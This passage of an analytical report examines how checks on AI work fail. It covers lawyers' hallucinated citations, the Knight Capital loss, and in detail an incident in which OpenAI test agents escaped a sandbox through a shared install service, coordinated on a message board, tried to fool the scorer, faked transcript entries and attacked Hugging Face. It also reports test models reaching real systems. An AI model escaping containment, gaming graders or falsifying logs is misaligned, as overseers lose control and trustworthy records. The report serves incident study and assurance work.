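Human checks can overlap just as badly, so several signatures on a filing may not mean several independent checks. In a Kansas patent case, only one lawyer had used AI, according to iTiger's *Judge fines lawyers $12,000 over AI-generated submissions in patent case*, but Thyagarajan reports in Bar and Bench that all five lawyers who signed the filings broke Rule 11.

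Knowing that someone else will check can also make the first person less careful. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which a law firm partner put text from ChatGPT into a brief, knowing that other partners would review it. The lead lawyer did not think his final review included checking the cases. The opposing side found one invented case, then fourteen places where the cited cases did not support the brief's claims. The imagined firm's automatic lookup would have caught only the invented case.

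A written policy is weak evidence that anyone checks AI output. The Illinois firm's policy required lawyers to review AI output meticulously, and the partner had published on the dangers of unverified AI. Another firm, with more than 1,600 lawyers, had an AI policy from June 2023. The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* (2025) reports that the firm made citation checks compulsory only in September 2025, after a bankruptcy court had found fabricated citations in one of its filings.

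When someone catches an error, the correction also needs to be checked. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented.

In several of these incidents, an opponent or a judge was the first to notice the problem, but a firm can't count on that outside safeguard. The National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes an appeal in which the opposing lawyers also missed two non-existent cases, and the court criticised them for it.

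### A trading loss from the wrong software

Financial firms can often correct an error and report it to their regulator without making it public. One well-documented older case involved ordinary trading software, not an AI agent. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had copied new software to only seven of eight servers, and nobody else checked the work. The eighth server ran old code that sent out millions of unintended orders.

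Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error, but nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse.

The false claim was that the software in service was the software that had been tested, which is also the last sub-claim in the argument for the agent that sorts financial-crime alerts. More tests of the new software would not have helped. Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's order. The failure described in the order was obvious within minutes, but a bank whose agent wrongly dismissed money-laundering alerts might not find out for years, so public cases probably under-represent such failures.

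### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed accounts of agents going wrong come from a test at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. During the test, hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and compromised part of its live systems.

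OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 technical report that it had intended to isolate the agents from the internet. The agents had no direct connection, but they shared an internal service for installing software, which linked them to one another and, indirectly, to the internet. The lack of a direct connection was therefore not enough to show that no agent could reach the internet.

The shared service also let one agent's discovery spread to the others. If each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. If that agent shares what it learned, all 1,200 might get out. A bank whose agents share a tool server could test for this by leaving a harmless note in one agent's session and checking whether another agent can read it.

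A second false assumption was that the agents could solve the tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Raftari (2026) argues in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* that an agent with an impossible task needs an approved way to stop, such as reporting that it is blocked. A payments agent needs the same option when nobody can find a document it requires.

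Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The table is based on OpenAI's own account.

| Date | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents went on exchanging messages |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents misusing the shared service | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
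| 5 July | An outage and an alert revealed that agents had taken control of the service | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert pointed to the ExploitGym test | OpenAI stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The monitoring worked better than the response to it. In early July, responders fixed the technical faults they had found, but the leaders responsible did not recognise the importance of the messages between agents. A new message board appeared the day after testing resumed. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack first, without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

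OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company expanded the monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what to look for. An alert also doesn't stop anything by itself, as the one on 27 June showed. The new rule for the most severe alerts may matter more, because staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

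### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at the company. Two of the three work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

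They received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board and about 700 that had joined the attack. They could not run the research model that led the attack or collect data directly from OpenAI's systems. Their agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

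The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the investigation would probably get a substrate grade of 0 for the Sol agents and an evidence grade of 1, because OpenAI supplied the records. The findings may still be right, and the investigators are unusually open about their limits. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that a thorough investigation would require being able to run every model involved and search the training data.

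The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents expected the scorer to check how they got each answer, although OpenAI's setup had no such check. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

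The accounts of whether the records were reliable are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96, or about 7%, of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if those logs are separate from these transcripts. The false entries looked like small trials, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler ones. This is another reason to check an agent's transcript against a record the agent cannot access.

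Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions the company gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

### Test environments that were not closed

OpenAI's agents got past a boundary that the company had tried to enforce, whereas in tests of Anthropic's and Google's models the boundary was never in place. Raftari reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models reached real systems because an outside party's test environment was misconfigured. The instructions described an offline simulation, but the environment had a live internet connection.

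One false premise therefore weakened two safeguards. Nothing blocked the network, and a model that had been told everything was simulated had less reason to be careful. Anthropic had also switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards for the tests. One model treated signs that its target was real as part of the exercise, but another stopped when it recognised that its target was real. An engineer could easily have found the network fault without running a model, by checking whether the test machine could reach a harmless outside address.

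Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions but missed a fourth incident, from January, because it left some sessions out of the review. The company later found the incident and disclosed it in September. Because of the omitted sessions, the first review could not support a claim about all of Anthropic's tests, however carefully staff read the sessions it included.

In May, Google's Gemini accessed the systems of three real organisations during a test by Irregular, a company that evaluates the security of AI models. Google said that Gemini mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases, but only after gaining access. The incident became public in September. Google reportedly had not disclosed it earlier because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage. Raftari found no public technical report from Google, so outsiders can't check that judgement or establish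 exactly what happened.

Meta has also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for an incident in its own testing. The fact that two companies had the same tester is a good reason to look for a common cause. Anthropic's and Google's incidents also both included an invented target with the same name as a real organisation. The tests may have shared a scenario, or two test writers may have made the same mistake independently.

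Raftari says the evidence on Google does not establish the same technical cause as in Anthropic's incidents. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI called other incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute separate from the Hugging Face attack. To determine whether the incidents shared a setup, investigators would have to compare the environments' settings, find out who approved them, and check whether the companies used the same template. Until someone publishes such a comparison, a shared setup is plausible but unproven.

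### Failures that nobody reported

A single incident can disprove a claim that a failure is impossible, and a good account of it shows which step in the argument was wrong, but neither shows how often the failure happens. The Straits Times reports that the French lawyer Damien Charlotin has collected 1,600 court documents with AI errors from 35 countries. The collection relies on contributors and is incomplete. It also doesn't include the total number of filings lawyers prepared with AI, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. The count could rise because lawyers make more mistakes, more of them use AI, or more people check.

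An incident rate can mislead if it counts sessions in which the incident couldn't have happened. Three incidents in Anthropic's 141,006 sessions is about one in 47,000. But if only 1,000 of those sessions had the live internet connection needed for such an incident, the rate among them would be about one in 333.

If two people search the same filings separately, the overlap between their findings helps to estimate how many problems both missed. Suppose an opponent finds invented cases in 60 filings, a court clerk finds them in 50, and 30 filings are on both lists. The opponent found 30 of the clerk's 50, or 60%. If the searches are independent, the opponent also found about 60% of all the filings with invented cases, so there are about 100. Together the two searches found 80, so they missed about 20. The number missed is probably higher, because both people will tend to notice the same crude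 inventions.

Published decisions rarely allow this calculation, because the judge often learns about the problem from the opponent. A random sample would give a more direct estimate. If a court checked every citation in 1,000 randomly chosen filings and found invented cases in 20, the rate would be about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2% to 3.1%. A bank could do the same with alerts its agent recommended dismissing, if investigators review them without seeing the agent's recommendation.
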